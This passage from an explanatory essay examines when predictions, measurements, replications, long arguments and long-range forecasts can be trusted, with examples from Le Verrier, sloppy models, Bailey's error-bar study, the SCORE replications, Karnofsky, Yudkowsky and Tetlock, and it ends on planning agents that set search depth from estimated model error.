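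Astronomers could, however, test each explanation on evidence other than Mercury's orbit. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury would move as observed if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. But the same change would make the Moon's orbit rotate about 140 arcseconds a century faster, and Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled that out by 1903. Photographs of several eclipses in the same decade showed no sign of the hypothetical planet Vulcan. Astronomers therefore had good reason to reject both explanations years before they had a better one.

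Le Verrier predicted Neptune's direction well, but not its distance or mass. He put the planet 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, when the true figure is 30, and made it about twice as heavy as it is. The two errors largely cancelled, because a heavier planet farther away pulls on Uranus in much the same way. The observations of Uranus were enough to determine Neptune's direction in those decades, but not its mass and distance separately. By 1900, Le Verrier's orbit would have put the planet more than 20 degrees from its true position.

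### Why predictions can survive ignorance of detail

Galle needed only a direction, and the data happened to determine it. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) argue in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* that models in many sciences work for a similar reason. These models, called "sloppy", may have dozens of parameters (adjustable numbers), but their predictions depend almost entirely on a few "stiff" combinations of them, so the other combinations can be badly wrong without affecting the predictions much.

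They measure stiffness with the Fisher information matrix, which expresses how easily data could distinguish two nearby settings of the parameters:

distance² = Σ g(i, j) × δ(i) × δ(j)

Here δ(i) is the difference in parameter i between the two settings, g(i, j) is an entry in the matrix, and the sum covers every pair of parameters. The matrix's eigenvalues rank combinations of parameters from the stiffest to the sloppiest. In models of radioactive decay, a neural network and signalling inside cells, each eigenvalue was smaller than the one before by a roughly constant factor. If two eigenvalues differ by a factor of ten billion, the sloppier combination takes ten billion times as much data to measure and affects the model's behaviour 100,000 times less.

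Their simplest example is a particle that hops along a row of sites. At each step it stays put or moves up to three sites in either direction, so the model has seven parameters, one for the probability of each move. Suppose that under rule A all seven moves are equally likely. Under rule B the particle never moves exactly two sites, and the other five moves are equally likely. The average squared move is 4 under both rules, so after 100 steps the particle is typically about 20 sites from where it started (the square root of 4 × 100).

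| Outcome | Rule A | Rule B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly two sites from the start after one step | 29% | 0% |
| More than 20 sites from the start after 100 steps | 31% | 31% |
| The same, if a barrier turns every two-site move into staying put | 23% | 31% |

After one step, a few dozen particles are enough to tell the rules apart. After 100 steps, the chances of being more than 20 sites away differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point, so detecting the difference would take tens of millions of particles. Machta and colleagues found the same pattern in their calculation. All seven parameters matter equally after one step, but as the steps accumulate, some come to matter far more than others. Here, not knowing the details matters less as the chain gets longer, whereas in a chaotic system small errors grow.

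A longer chain also requires the stiffest combinations to be known more accurately. Shifting one percentage point of probability from one-site moves left to one-site moves right makes the particle drift only 2 sites in 100 steps, but 200 sites in 10,000 steps, which is as large as the random spread.

This is why physicists can predict how ink spreads in water without knowing the shape of a water molecule. They need the drift and the rate of spreading, which are easy to measure directly. *Invariance before structure* (2026) calls this parameter-space compression. It distinguishes this from state-space compression, in which a coarse description of a system's state predicts its future better than a microscopic description does. The weather networks that did best with only the slow variables may be an example of state-space compression.

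### Interventions and extremes

The last row of the table shows how a sloppy model can fail. Someone who had only watched particles spread for 100 steps would know the rate of spreading but nothing about the two-site moves. They could predict the next 100 steps very well, but not the effect of the barrier, because that depends on the two-site moves. The effect of a drug that blocks one reaction in a cell may be hard to predict for a similar reason. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made the related argument that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour in response.

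Extreme outcomes depend on the details too. A particle is about six times as likely to end up at least 200 sites to the right under rule B as under rule A, although the two rules give almost identical results for ordinary distances. This outcome is far too rare to matter for a single particle, but it is the kind that a search for unusual cases is meant to find.

Machta and colleagues add that models in biology and other fields are sloppy only when scientists fit them to collective behaviour. Experiments that measure one parameter at a time would remove the ranking and provide the information needed to plan an intervention. In physics, a large gap between the scale of the details and the scale of the observations explains which details can be ignored. Many other fields have no such gap, so scientists in those fields often can't derive the simpler model or predict where it will fail.

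### Error bars on physical constants

Scientists give a measurement an error bar so that anyone building on it knows how far to trust it. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared published error bars in physics with better values obtained later. According to a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside intervals that should have missed only 2% of the time. In seven smaller sets of measurements, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

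Their history of speed-of-light measurements shows that such errors can persist. For about 25 years, the error bars on the recommended values did not include the modern figure. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* recounts that a dip in the measured values in the 1930s and 1940s even led some physicists to propose that the speed of light was changing. The post suggests that such runs of error occur partly because researchers look harder for mistakes when a result is unexpected, so mistakes that bring a result closer to the expected value tend to survive.

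In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) checked error bars on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Bailey divided the difference between pairs of measurements of the same quantity by their combined error. If errors followed a bell curve, the difference would exceed two combined errors in 4.6% of pairs and five combined errors in fewer than one pair in a million.

| Measurements | Differ by more than 2 combined errors | Differ by more than 5 |
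| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |
| Seven physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

Some of the causes were impossible to anticipate. At LEP, a particle collider near Geneva, leakage current from nearby electric trains flowed through the vacuum pipe and disturbed the magnets. Others were blunders, as when one laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 units, with a stated error of 0.82, when the true value was about 31.

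By this test, physicists are hardly better than medical researchers at judging their own errors. Physics is easier to build on mainly because its errors are smaller and shrink faster. Uncertainties in nuclear and particle physics halve about every 15 years. A new nuclear measurement is typically twice as precise as the best earlier one, while a new medical measurement is typically less precise than the best earlier one, because halving the uncertainty can require four times as many patients.

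The history of the speed of light shows that when people build on a measurement, a small error matters more than an accurate estimate of that error. In 1941 Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is about 16 higher, so his estimate missed by four times its stated error. The error was still only 0.0055%, or about 5.5 metres in a radar measurement of 100 kilometres. Most users would never have noticed it, but surveyors who began measuring long distances by radar in the 1940s did, because their results disagreed with ground surveys. That disagreement helped to correct the constant. Building on a result can therefore test it, if the new use requires enough precision and there is another measurement to compare with.

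A laboratory can be much more reliable at some kinds of measurement than at others. When the six most active national laboratories compared physical standards such as masses and lengths, large disagreements were much rarer than in the data as a whole. The same laboratories did no better than others on measurements such as the amount of mercury in a salmon sample. A laboratory's reputation is a poor guide to the reliability of a measurement unless it was earned on measurements of that kind.

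### Replication studies

In many fields, a published finding is a claim that an effect exists, and the natural test is to repeat the study with new data. The Open Science Collaboration did this for 100 psychology studies in 2015. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but 36% of the replications did. The New York Times (2026) reports a 39% success rate, which matches the share that the replication teams judged successful.

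The largest recent test is the SCORE programme, which involved 865 researchers over seven years, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. A replication succeeded if it gave a significant result in the original direction, and 49.3% of papers met that standard. The typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, so small replication samples explain few of the failures.

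| Field | Papers tested | Share replicated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education | 13 | 63% |
| Political science | 15 | 52% |
| Sociology | 18 | 51% |
| Psychology | 58 | 49% |
| Business | 36 | 47% |
| Economics | 24 | 43% |

Chance could easily produce the differences between these fields. Laboratory biology doesn't look better. The New York Times reports that fewer than half of 50 cancer-biology experiments held up. In 2025, the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported success rates of 15% to 45%, depending on the criterion, after repeating 47 biomedical experiments.

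The test of combined errors allows social science to be compared with physics on a common measure. Bailey applied it to 87 of the pairs from the 2015 psychology project, and 31% differed by more than two combined errors. That is worse than medicine or particle physics, but slightly better than the comparisons between laboratories. Social science and physics differ more in how much a typical error matters. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the SCORE replications, which means that the share of variation one factor accounts for (the square of the correlation) fell from about 6% to 1%. An error of that size can remove most of the effect that someone hoped to build on, whereas Birge's error left the first four digits of the speed of light correct.

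A single replication doesn't prove a claim true or false. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions of successful replication, which gave success rates from 29% to 75%. López-Nicolás (2026) reanalysed the SCORE data in *Evaluation of replication success* and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to determine whether a claim is true. When the reanalysis combined each pair of studies and corrected for bias in the original, it rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 59% to 81% of cases, depending on the method. Many of the original effects may therefore be real but much smaller than reported.

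If an argument depends on three independent findings and each has a 49% chance of replicating, all three will replicate about 12% of the time. Tyner and colleagues write that "the problem to solve is not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence." A researcher who knew that only half the findings would replicate could test each one before relying on it.

Errors can also enter between collecting the data and publishing the result. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026), teams reran the analyses of 64 recent articles on the original data. They could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from the final dataset but only 28% from the raw data, mainly because the steps in between, such as excluding participants and constructing variables, were hard to reconstruct. AI is making such checks much cheaper. In *An LLM Workflow That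 Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to rerun the published code and data of 4,452 economics articles. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices, though a discrepancy need not affect the main conclusion. These checks can catch wrong calculations, but testing whether the effect appears again requires new data.

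### What survives when a theory is replaced

Replication tests single findings, but Newton's law had passed every test for well over a century before it failed. Philosophers disagree about what such a record justifies. Scientific realists argue that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. Larry Laudan replied in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) with a list of once-successful theories that scientists later abandoned, including those of phlogiston (a substance that burning was supposed to release), caloric (a fluid that was supposed to be heat), and the ether (a medium that was supposed to carry light). If those theories succeeded without being true, today's successful theories may also be untrue.

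John Worrall tried to accept both arguments in *Structural Realism: The Best of Both Worlds?* (1989). In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects, on the assumption that light is a vibration in a solid-like ether. When light strikes a surface head-on, the reflected share is

((n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂))²

where n₁ and n₂ are the refractive indices of the two materials. For air (1.0) and glass (1.5), that gives 4%. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory treats light as an electromagnetic wave and gives the same equations, and they outlived the ether altogether. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure, meaning the relations that the equations describe. On this view, the part of a theory that people can expect to last is its mathematical structure.

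Caloric theory is a fairly good example of this. In 1824 Sadi Carnot used it to argue that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works. Physicists later dropped the theory but kept that conclusion.

The mathematician Max Newman raised the best-known objection to structural realism in 1928, against a similar proposal by Bertrand Russell. Suppose someone reports that seven people have the structure of an organisation with one head, two deputies and two assistants under each deputy. If they don't say what relation connects the people, the report is true of any seven people, because anyone can write seven names into such a chart. The report becomes informative only when they add that the lines mean "gives orders to", which is knowledge of more than structure. Similarly, the claim that unobserved things stand in some relations with a given structure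 tells us almost nothing except how many things there are. Structural realists can reply that the equations also make predictions about things people can observe. Critics answer that the claim then amounts to little more than saying the predictions are right, which Laudan could accept.

Someone who wants to build on a theory needs to know in advance which parts will survive and under what conditions, so it isn't enough to know that some of its structure will. Fresnel's equations survived intact, but that is unusual. Newton's survived only as an approximation for weak gravity and speeds well below that of light, and astronomers learned those conditions from the theory that replaced his. Sloppy models offer a partial guide, since a theory is more likely to keep its predictions if they depend on quantities that would stay the same even if the underlying details were very different. Applying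 this guide still requires knowing what kinds of details are possible.

People can rely on a theory within the range where it has been tested, even if they disagree about whether it is true. An optician can use Fresnel's figure of 4% for the light reflected from a glass surface whether or not an ether exists. The disagreement matters when an inference goes outside the tested range, as Le Verrier's did when he applied Newtonian gravity to Mercury. According to *Scientific progress goes zig-zag*, if K of the N results so far have been big surprises, the chance that the next one will be is roughly K/N. But this rule assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, and the theory's long record with more distant planets was weak evidence about the planet closest to the Sun.

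### Conditions that make testing easier

Some sciences may produce dependable models because their problems are easier to test. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (adamShimi, 2022) lists assumptions that scientists and engineers often make without noticing. The first three are that the problem has known limits, that researchers can study the phenomenon directly, and that they can try repeatedly without causing a disaster. For example, bridge builders know roughly what loads to expect, and the Apollo engineers tested parts until the parts stopped breaking.

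These conditions fit much of the record in physics. Measurements of the speed of light were bounded, direct and repeatable, so physicists eventually found even a persistent error. But the conditions aren't sufficient. Psychologists can study people directly and repeat most experiments safely, yet about half of the tested findings failed to replicate. Laboratories comparing samples of the same material also meet all three conditions, and they disagreed more often than any other group in Bailey's data. Direct access isn't strictly necessary either, since geologists have learned a great deal about events nobody witnessed by studying the many traces they left.

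Three further assumptions on adamShimi's list help explain the exceptions: researchers can study the phenomenon in isolation, its future behaviour resembles what they can observe now, and it responds to interventions in a straightforward way. Planets meet these conditions unusually well, but people do not, because they react to policies and to predictions about themselves, and a result from one group may not carry over to another.

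adamShimi wrote the list as a warning to researchers working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and argued that all six assumptions fail there. It is a list of reasons for caution, and nobody appears to have tested it as a theory of why sciences succeed. The replication record suggests a narrower reading, in which easy and repeated testing mainly determines how soon researchers discover an error. A field that meets the conditions can still publish many wrong results if its researchers don't repeat one another's work.

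## Long arguments and forecasts made by people

Many decisions can't wait for repeated tests, and some questions can't be tested at all. A donor choosing between charities, or a physicist asked whether an experiment could destroy the Earth, may have little to go on except an argument. Explicit reasoning relies mostly on theories that a person can put into words, but a human world-model also contains habits, gut expectations and trust in other people.

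Arguing also involves search. People think of many arguments and keep the most convincing one, or they hear the one that a skilled advocate has kept. As with the optimizer's curse, an argument can be selected because it is sound or because its flaw is hard to see. People therefore have some reason to distrust even an argument they can find no flaw in.

### One chain of estimates or several views

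*Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes two ways of making such decisions. A sequence thinker breaks the decision into key questions, makes a best guess on each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and weighs their conclusions against each other. Perspectives that seem unreliable get limited influence, however extreme their conclusions.

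Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people colonize space. The sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for each, then halves the vaccination estimate twice to allow for errors. The thinker cuts the space estimate by 95% because the calculation is speculative, by 75% for doubts about competence, by 80% because experts prefer the vaccination charity, and by another 95% because charities like the vaccination one have a better record. These cuts reduce the space estimate 8,000-fold. Space research still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccination estimate, and guesses about the value of colonizing space can easily be that large. The cluster thinker counts the calculation as one weak point in favour of space research and chooses vaccination, because the more dependable considerations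 favour it.

A single wrong probability can make the conclusion of a long argument badly wrong, which is a large part of the case for cluster thinking. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten propositions that together support signing up for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, and gave each a probability of 50–80%. Their product is between 0.1% and 11%. If the right figure for one of them were 0.001%, the result would be at least 50,000 times too high. Karnofsky also imagines a drunk person who has just thought of what seems like an excellent reason to jump from a height. Adjusting the probabilities wouldn't help much, because the person would choose the adjustments with the same impaired judgment, so a fixed limit on how much any such argument can count is safer.

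He trusts long chains in some scientific and engineering problems, where, he writes, the explicit calculation is so much more reliable than any other perspective that both styles give the same answer. He also gives more weight to people who have investigated every step of their argument thoroughly, and admits that he was too slow to accept several ideas because he hadn't realised how much work lay behind them. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it produces new ideas in a form that others can examine, but he would use cluster thinking for the final choice. How far to trust a chain depends on what he calls robustness, which he defines, imprecisely by his own account, as roughly the chance that the conclusion would stay the same if the thinker learned more.

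A good single model could include all these doubts without a special rule. Suppose charities' true values follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and every estimate has a standard error as large as the estimate. The formula that Smith and Winkler use to shrink estimates then turns an estimate of 10 into about 0.1 and an estimate of 1,000 into about 0.001, so the more extravagant claim counts for less. Karnofsky accepts that an ideal reasoner would do something like this, and regards both styles as approximations to it. But if a few charities really are thousands of times better than the rest, a bell curve is the wrong prior, and shrinking estimates this much would hide the best options.

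Robert Wiblin raised a similar worry in a comment on the post. If astronomers discovered that the universe is 10^22 times larger than anyone had thought, the cluster thinker's ranking would stay the same, because the space charity already had the maximum score for potential impact. Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that it fails in the cases where the stakes are highest.

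Another commenter, Nick Beckstead, pointed out a flaw in Karnofsky's proposed formula for combining models, which gives less weight to models with larger margins of error. If one model values a bet at 1,000, give or take 10, and another values it at 10,000, give or take 100, the formula gives about 1,089. Beckstead suggested weighting the models by probability instead, which would give 5,500 if both were equally likely. With margins that narrow, at least one of the models must be wrong, so neither average deserves much confidence. In the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested finding out why the models disagree, which seems better.

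### Arguments one cannot refute

In *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* (2010), Anna Salamon discusses people who avoid thinking a question through for fear of ending up with worse beliefs. She considers the fear reasonable, because people who act on their theories often do worse than people who follow habit. One of her examples is Ted Kaczynski, a gifted mathematician who murdered people because of a theory about technology. She thinks his beliefs were no crazier than the average person's, but he was unusually willing to act on them.

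Salamon's examples don't settle the matter. One commenter objected that they show people putting ideals above personal gain, which is different from putting reasoning above instinct, and another thought that religious wars are mostly about territory and group loyalty. Her advice doesn't depend on the examples, though. She compares explicit reasoning to a friend who is often wrong but whose advice is harmless once you know which subjects they get wrong. She suggests identifying those subjects by comparing the track records of theories, experts and intuitions on each kind of question. She acknowledges evidence that people are bad at discounting a source they know to be unreliable, but expects that keeping track of its failures would at least help. When arguments conflict, Karnofsky would weigh them up, while Salamon would take the conflict as a sign of confusion and look for more information.

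In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), later reposted on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a fringe history of the ancient world, when he was young. He found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which did too. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other fringe historians, who were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted each other, so most of them had to be wrong. He concluded that his own sense of being convinced was worthless in that field. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe, even when he can't fault an argument against it.

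Alexander justifies this with Bayes' rule, under which a convincing argument is evidence for a theory only if true theories are more likely than false ones to have such an argument. Suppose a theory has a prior probability of one in 1,000, and 90% of true theories have a convincing argument. If 90% of false theories also have one, hearing the argument leaves the probability unchanged. If only 1% of false theories do, the probability rises to about 8%. If the argument is a computer-checked proof, and only one false theory in a million has one, the probability rises to 99.9%. A person can therefore reasonably ignore a brilliant book about the Bronze Age but immediately accept a strange theorem that has a computer-checked proof.

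This policy also discards true and surprising conclusions, because someone who can't tell good arguments from bad ones in a field has to ignore both. Alexander admits that only people without this resistance can discover that something basic is wrong and persuade others to consider it. He notes that the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird in some circles.

Deferring to respectable opinion fails when respectable people accept a bad argument. A law student who commented on the essay gave the example of *Buck v. Bell*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization in 1927. Nearly everyone involved had seemingly strong legal and scientific arguments for it. The only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons, and the student couldn't tell whether he had been wise or lucky.

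It is also unsafe to rely on the people who have studied an argument most closely. Suppose an argument has five steps, and each convinces 70% of the people who reach it, whether or not it is sound. Only 17% will accept all five, and everyone else will stop at the first step they reject. The believers can then truthfully report that almost everyone who has worked through the whole argument agrees with it, and that each critic rejects a step that most people who reach it accept. Both statements would be true even if the conclusion were false.

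Karnofsky tries to keep some of the true surprises by making limited bets on new ideas that he expects to be flawed, provided the bets lead more people to test and improve the ideas. Starting GiveWell was one such bet, and he says its early estimates of the cost of saving a life were too optimistic.

### Six hurdles for Donald Trump

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes his explanation. He divided the campaign into six stages, from the early free-for-all to the party convention, and assumed Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each, which gives a 1.6% chance of surviving all six.

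Trump won the nomination. In March 2016, when he had passed four of the stages, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Silver's figures for the two remaining stages implied that Trump had a 25% chance, while prediction markets implied 74%.

Yudkowsky's main criticism concerns the probabilities for the later stages. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the candidate has passed all the earlier stages. If a candidate passes four stages that should have stopped him, the forecaster probably misunderstood the race. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the usual rules of party politics no longer applied, and that Trump had a 95% chance of passing each stage if they didn't apply and a 45% chance if they did. His chance of passing the first stage is then 50%, as Silver assumed, but his chance of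 passing each later stage, given that he passed the earlier ones, is higher.

| Stage | Fixed chance | Chance given success so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 50% | 62% |
| 4 | 50% | 71% |
| 5 | 50% | 79% |
| 6 | 50% | 86% |
| All six | 1.6% | 8.1% |
| Last two, after passing four | 25% | 68% |

These inputs are invented, but they show that modest doubt about one's own theory can make the estimated chance of succeeding at all six stages five times as high. Yudkowsky suspects that even people who know the rule don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.

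He describes two other faults. People may leave out alternative routes, although he doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's case. If a stage has a 50% chance of success, and a detour would work 40% of the time when it fails, the chance of getting past that stage is 70%. People also avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% will give any ten-step story at most 11%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more steps.

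Silver later agreed that he had made a mistake in forecasting Trump's chance of winning the nomination. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as writing that 2% or 5% was too low but 10% or 15% would have been reasonable. According to The Advocate, he described the early odds as educated guesses made without a statistical model. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* adds that during the previous contest, Silver had criticised experts for dismissing the candidate Herman Cain too quickly, and Cain dropped out a month later. Silver thought he had "over-learned" that lesson when he assessed Trump. He also pointed out that a single nomination can't show how accurate a probability was, since an event with a well-judged 8% chance still sometimes happens.

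The worst example of the fallacy that Yudkowsky gave was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he had left out other routes because he thought only one had a realistic chance. He had wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before calculating how high a probability would make him sign up. He conceded that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, and that his first version included too many categories for unspecified failures.

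Kaufman still thinks that estimating stage by stage is usually better than guessing the total, because it makes people notice steps they would otherwise miss. Others share the concern that people overrate long chains. Salamon lists overrating them among the common errors of explicit reasoning, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post worried much more about overconfidence in flimsy models than about excessive caution. Kaufman's best evidence comes from businesses, which estimate sales quite well by multiplying together the shares of customers who complete each step towards a purchase. But a business can measure those shares directly, among customers who have already reached each step, whereas Silver had no large set of Trump campaigns to measure.

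Neither side has counted how often staged estimates come out too high or too low. The direction of the error probably depends on who lists the steps, since people promoting a plan are likely to leave some out and people who doubt it are likely to add more.

### The chance that an argument is flawed

A plan fails if any necessary step fails, but the conclusion of an argument can be true even if a premise is false. If an argument has ten independent premises, each 90% likely, all ten are true 35% of the time. That is only a lower limit on the probability of the conclusion, which might also be true for some other reason. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the full calculation to disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely. If X is the disaster and A means that the experts' argument is sound, then

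P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

When experts argue that a disaster is unlikely, their estimate gives only the probability of disaster if their argument is sound. Suppose that estimate is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the overall risk, while the possibility that the argument is sound contributes only about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' estimate.

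| Estimate if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Chance of disaster if flawed | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion, from two independent arguments | 1 in a million that both are flawed | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a billion |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 10.04% |

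*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below one in 10^40 when speaking about the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Making the estimate that small adds no reassurance unless the argument behind it is almost equally certain. A possible flaw in the argument hardly matters when the estimate is 10%.

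The chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between one and ten papers in every thousand if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so serious errors must be more common than that. To find the weakest part of an argument, Ord and colleagues ask separately whether the underlying theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are right. If the chances of these are, for illustration, 99.9%, 99% and 90%, the whole argument has an 89% chance of being sound.

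The calculations can easily be the weakest of the three. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts do better and make one mistake per thousand simple calculations. At that rate, an analysis with a hundred calculations would still have about a 10% chance of containing a mistake, though not every mistake would change the conclusion. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones, not because of an error in the theory of gravity.

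When an estimate is one in a billion, uncertainty is more likely to raise it than lower it, because almost any other figure someone might reach after finding a flaw would be higher. P(X | not A), the probability of X if the argument fails, is harder to estimate because the argument can't supply it. It may still be very low. For example, finding a mistake in a proof that dropping a pencil can't destroy the world wouldn't make dropping one dangerous. In the first row of the table, the result of one in a million comes almost entirely from two guesses and is no more precise than they are. Ord and colleagues accept this, but argue that even crude guesses show when an expert's figure is too low to take literally.

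People can reduce the risk of a flaw by adding a second argument that relies on different assumptions, as the third row shows. Two arguments that share a theory give less protection than the table suggests, because one mistake could invalidate both. No argument can fully allow for its own failure, since that would take a further argument, which could also be wrong. Ord and colleagues would stop adding arguments when the remaining risk is small compared with the stakes.

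### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

People need a record of past arguments of a given kind to judge how often that kind fails. Such records are scarce for long-range forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser looked for them on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and found that many old forecasts were too vague to score and few came with probabilities. One forecast from 1980 was precise enough to score. It predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. But population changes slowly, so it was one of the easier things to predict.

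In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people for the probability of various changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these periods ended in 2022, and *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how accurate the forecasts were. One set of questions was about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. The other, from 1997 only, concerned where borders would change or regions would break away.

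The researchers gave each forecast a Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The table compares the average scores with the score from giving every question the same probability, equal to the overall frequency of change.

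| Questions | Forecasters | Average score | Score from the overall frequency | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.034 | 0.078 | 56% |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.057 | 0.076 | 25% |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.097 | 0.128 | 24% |
| Borders | Others | 0.092 | 0.128 | 28% |

Both groups showed some skill on both topics. On average, they also did better than a tougher benchmark that used the true frequency of change for each period, which nobody knew at the time. But specialist knowledge helped only with nuclear weapons. This may be because a weapons programme takes years and leaves evidence that specialists can interpret, whereas borders often move after wars or political collapses that surprise specialists too.

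Errors grew with time on both topics, about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Forecasting 25 years ahead instead of five added roughly 0.10 to the average error score for borders and 0.04 for nuclear weapons. Part of that gap exists because 23% of the border questions ended in a change over 25 years, compared with 12% of the nuclear ones, so the border questions left more room for error.

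This evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and just four of the first group and 11 of the second counted as nuclear specialists. Three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) account for every nuclear change. Participants answered quickly, on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts against histories that might have happened. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

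People making long-range forecasts also have to add up risk over time, and experiments show that they tend to underestimate how fast it accumulates. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in a century is 63%. The chance is lower if the 1% is an average over different views of how well deterrence works, because each peaceful year is then evidence that the risk is low.

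Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, so the results don't suggest that anyone could predict the winner of an election 25 years away. Accuracy fell faster on the topic where specialists had no advantage in the shorter forecasts. If that pattern held for more than two topics, people could use five-year records to judge which experts to listen to about the next 25 years.

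## Whether agents can learn where to search deeply

A planning agent needs to know before it acts where its world-model's predictions are reliable, so that it can look far ahead there and only two or three steps ahead elsewhere. The forecasters in Tetlock's study had to wait 25 years to learn which subjects they could predict, but several research groups have built planners that estimate their own reliability, and there is evidence that rats and people do something similar. These estimates work best where the agent can compare its predictions with what happened. Without such a record, they can be wrong in exactly the situations that a search tends to select.

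### Planning depth that depends on the state

In the method of Janner and colleagues, all simulated runs have the same length at any given point in training, even if the simulator is much better in some states than in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) lets the length vary with the state. The agent values a state by simulating h steps from it and adding a learned estimate of everything that follows. At h = 0 it uses only the learned estimate, so the simulator has no influence.

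To choose h, the agent has to know how far off an h-step estimate would be. Xiao and colleagues prove an upper limit:

error ≤ K × (γ × d₁ + γ² × d₂ + … + γ^h × d_h)

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the simulator's expected one-step errors along the path the real environment would take, γ is the discount factor, and K depends on how sharply the value estimate changes between neighbouring states. The sum has the same form as a sum of discounted rewards, so the agent can learn it the way it learns values, using the simulator's error on each recorded step in place of the reward. A state's accumulated error is high if the simulator predicts badly there or a few steps later. This needs no extra data, because every recorded step already includes the real next state.

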